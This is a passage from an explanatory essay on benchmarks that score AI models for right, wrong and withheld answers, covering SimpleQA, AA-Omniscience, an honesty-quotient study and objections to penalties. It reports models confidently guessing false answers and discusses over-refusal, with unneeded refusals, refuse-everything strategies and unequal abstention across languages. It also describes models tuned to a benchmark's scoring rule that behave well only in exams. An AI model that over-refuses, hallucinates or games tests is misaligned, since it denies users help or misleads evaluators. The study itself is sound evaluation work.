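The better model has the lower curve. In the 100-question example, the abstaining model has a risk of 6% at 64% coverage, and the guesser has a risk of 31% at full coverage. If the guesser is less confident about its guesses than about its other answers, both points lie on the same curve. Confidence then separates the questions each model can answer from those it can't equally well, and the models differ only in how many questions they answer.

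The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If the calibrated model halved every confidence it reported, its curve would stay the same, but a developer who set the threshold at 75% would see no answers. The model from the first section that reports 75% on everything is perfectly calibrated, but its curve is flat, with a risk of 25% at any coverage.

A tester has to read abstention, accuracy and calibration together. A model can reach a low error rate by answering almost nothing, and a high accuracy by guessing at everything. Calibration measured only on the answers given also looks better than it should if the model answers only the questions it finds easy. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, therefore asks leaderboards to publish all three, and to score right, wrong and withheld answers separately at a range of penalties. Drawing a risk–coverage curve requires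 a confidence for each question. Re-scoring the same answers at many penalties does not produce one, as Ravikumar points out, because the model's behaviour stays fixed.

### SimpleQA and penalties that no model can meet

SimpleQA's grader already sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Ravikumar used the published results of eight models from 2024 to see how penalties would change the ranking. The table shows five of the eight.

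| Model | Not attempted | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 | −34.1 |

GPT-4o ranks second of the eight models on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, although it answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly. The best of these models was right on 47% of the questions it attempted, well below the 67% needed to break even at this penalty. Every model therefore lost points by answering, and a program that always abstains would have beaten them all. The ranking favoured the models that answered least. When no model reaches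 the break-even threshold, a penalised ranking is a poor measure of knowledge, which is a good reason to publish rankings at several penalties.

These models are long out of date. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the same questions right, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that some models reach nearly 100%, presumably with web search. Newer tests have partly replaced SimpleQA, including SimpleQA Verified, on which He and colleagues' stated thresholds had little effect, and the FACTS leaderboard, which according to Ravikumar reports both models' accuracy and how often they hedge.

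### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is the most closely watched of the newer tests. A right answer counts +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, and the net score runs from −100 to 100. This scoring sets a fixed confidence threshold of 50%, above which answering raises the expected score.

The firm also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. In the 100-question example, the guesser's rate is 31/31, or 100%, and the abstaining model's is 4/40, or 10%.

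When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to few hallucinations, and the scores of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, but only four of 40 models were above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Scores then rose quickly. On a leaderboard from about April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but only the third-best net score, 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score, 33. Its accuracy was at most 56%, so it got at most 23% wrong. By about September, GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy, 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the questions wrong and left about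 9% unanswered. Roughly a quarter of the answers it gave were therefore false.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or were already public, and corrected ambiguous ones. Scores on this version, v1.1, aren't comparable with earlier scores. On the late-2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, so its net score is at least 58 even if it never abstains. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

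Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, adds that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. At 45% accuracy, a 4.2% rate means that Carbon answers only about 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. Carbon would need an accuracy of about 60% to match Claude Fable 5.2's minimum net score.

The hallucination rate is as misleading as accuracy when read alone. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with one billion parameters. A model that small can correctly answer few questions about obscure facts, so it can only reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly all the others.

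Artificial Analysis now also counts abstention in its main index, a general ranking of models. AA-Omniscience has 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. If both figures enter as plain percentages, the guesser in the 100-question example would earn 6.9 of these 15 points and the abstaining model 10.5. A separate Artificial Analysis index uses the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed for existing benchmarks.

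### Questions that nobody can answer

AbstentionBench instead asks questions that nobody can answer, such as the one about the dose for a dog of unknown weight. The right response is the same for every model, which makes grading simple. Ravikumar contrasts these with questions that have an answer, but one that a particular model does not know. A test built from those questions needs a different answer key for each model, which Ravikumar calls an open problem.

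Abstaining on the dog question shows that a model detected a missing number, but the model might still fail to detect that it never learned someone's birthday. A test with such questions also needs answerable ones, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tried to test a model's own limits more directly. They wrote 3,000 questions, a quarter each about invented people and things, events after the model's training data ended, obscure facts, and documents in which they had blacked out the answer. They then asked each model for its confidence in a separate turn.

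Their *Epistemic Honesty Quotient* combines three scores. The share of questions on which the model abstains or hedges counts for 30%, the share on which it avoids an unqualified false answer counts for 45%, and 1 minus the expected calibration error on its unqualified answers counts for 25%. Fifteen models completed the test in August 2026, but the researchers left one out of the comparison because many of its answers were cut off. The table shows five of the remaining fourteen.

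| Model | Abstains or hedges | Avoids unqualified false answers | Calibration score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 84.0% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 88.9% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.9% | 60.6% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 36.9% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 34.7% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Models that withhold answers more often aren't always better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku withheld answers most often but was only moderately calibrated, while GPT-5.4-mini answered almost every question and had the second-best calibration of the fourteen models. With so few models, Şenol and colleagues could neither establish nor rule out a link between withholding answers and calibration.

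The researchers ran a control experiment to check that low scores didn't come from poor reading. When they restored the blacked-out text in 259 documents, the models answered correctly 99.2% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right but ranked twelfth overall.

The overall score is seriously flawed as a guide to choosing a model. Leaving calibration aside, an abstention adds 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 points, a correct unqualified answer adds only 0.45, and a false unqualified answer adds nothing. The weights make sense for questions the model can't answer. But the models answered about 24% of the obscure-fact questions correctly and without hedging, and they would have scored higher on those by claiming not to know.

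The grading adds further uncertainty. A rule-based program labelled the responses, and two people independently labelled a sample of 560. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.91, but the program's agreement with their final labels was only 0.41. Its agreement was higher, at 0.67, for separating restraint from plain answers, but it understated restraint by about 14 percentage points, and did so less for Claude models than for others. The same four Claude models ranked highest under the human labels, but the spread from 0.31 to 0.81 is probably too wide. The protocol also excluded any response that used reasoning, so the scores don't measure how current models perform when they reason before answering.

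### Objections to penalising wrong answers

Any particular threshold is arbitrary. A wrong capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong acronym, and the test gives no way to tell which the user had in mind. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but reply that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if someone picked it at random. A single model can score best at every stated threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a low one favors models that answer more often, and a high one favors models that abstain more often.

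Ravikumar adds that any set of three rewards, for right, wrong and withheld answers, produces the same ranking as some single threshold. A leaderboard that covers all thresholds therefore covers all possible penalties. It could also average a model's scores evenly over all thresholds, which rewards the model for reporting its confidence honestly, as the RLCR reward does. Weighting every threshold equally is still a choice, but it is easier to defend than choosing a single penalty.

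Users may also dislike frequent refusals. The abstaining model in the example withholds 36 answers, and guessing would have got 9 of them right. A stated threshold helps because it can be set to zero, and GPT-5-mini's jump from answering 37% of questions to 98.5% shows that a cautious model can guess on request. However, users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so the developer must still choose a default, and none of these tests measures which default users prefer. There is also often a better alternative to a guess than a bare refusal. "Sometime in autumn" would be a useful answer to the birthday question, but a test that counts only right, wrong and withheld answers has no category for it.

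A third worry is that models will learn the scoring rule. To some extent they should, because the test is meant to encourage a model to answer when the penalty for a mistake is 1 and abstain when it is 9. But a model might learn to do this only in exams. With a fixed penalty, as in AA-Omniscience, a developer can tune a model to the 50% threshold, and the score won't measure how the model behaves when the penalty is larger. Varying the threshold makes such tuning harder, especially if the test uses values that were absent from training. To measure what the model does by default, a test must also include questions that state no scoring rule.

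Penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. If the key is wrong on 6.5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly gets 93.5% under plain accuracy. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, it scores 93.5 − 58.5 = 35 out of 100. Testers should fix a benchmark's errors before they add large penalties to it.

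Average scores can also hide which users get refusals. A model may reasonably abstain more often on medical questions in Swahili than in English if it knows less in Swahili. But it may also abstain more in Swahili on questions it would get right equally often in either language. Ravikumar recommends comparing abstention and accuracy across groups on questions of similar difficulty.

The last objection is that scoring reform is unnecessary because developers have already made models more honest through post-training. Ravikumar accepts that they have narrowed the gap, but conjectures that closing it requires scoring reform. AA-Omniscience scores rose from barely above zero to 44 in under a year, while most other benchmarks presumably still gave no credit for abstaining. This rise is weak evidence for either side, because part of it came from greater knowledge and developers could anticipate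 the test.

### Would any of these tests tell ignorance from a slip?

None of these scores distinguishes slips from failed guesses. In the 100-question example, the guesser loses 3 points for each of its 4 slips and each of its 27 failed guesses. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA contain mostly facts to recall, so ignorance and recall failure probably cause most of the errors, but neither test measures this.

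Şenol and colleagues' document questions come closest. When the document contains the answer, a wrong response must be a slip or a misreading, because the model was given the fact it needed. When the researchers have removed the answer, any value the model gives is invented. In 95.8% of the pairs, the models withheld an answer when the document was incomplete and answered correctly when it was complete. But each model saw each version only once, so the test can't show what a model usually gets right.

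A test that separated the two would need to put each question to the model in several ways. The tester would forbid abstention and collect repeated answers to measure how often the model can succeed, then supply the relevant text to see whether it fails because it lacks the fact. WikiProfile's storage tasks could then separate missing facts from failed recall, and Humanity's First Exam could supply tasks that people have confirmed to be easy. The tester would run the scored version last, with a stated threshold and permission to abstain. The results would report abstention separately for questions the model can't answer, where it should be high, and for tasks it can usually do, where it should be low.

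The scoring would also have to change, because a model that can only answer or abstain can't raise its score by distinguishing between causes of its uncertainty. A test could also let it try again or look something up, for a deduction in points. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model has an 80% chance of being right on each of two questions, and the test deducts 0.1 points for either five tries or one search. Suppose also that the search finds any fact but doesn't help with counting, and that slips are independent across tries.

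| Action | Half-known fact | Counting task with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Answer once | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Take the majority of five tries | +0.10 | +0.67 |
| Look it up | +0.90 | +0.10 |

A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of doubt would have to use the same action for both. Its best option would be to look everything up, which would average 0.50, compared with 0.78 for a model that can distinguish them.

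Such a test would require many responses, since ten forced answers to each of 1,000 questions already come to 10,000 per model. Its labels would also differ between models and go out of date with each new version. Ravikumar suggests grouping questions by subject or observed difficulty in the meantime. This requires fewer responses, but a question can be hard because few models know the fact or because many of them slip on it.
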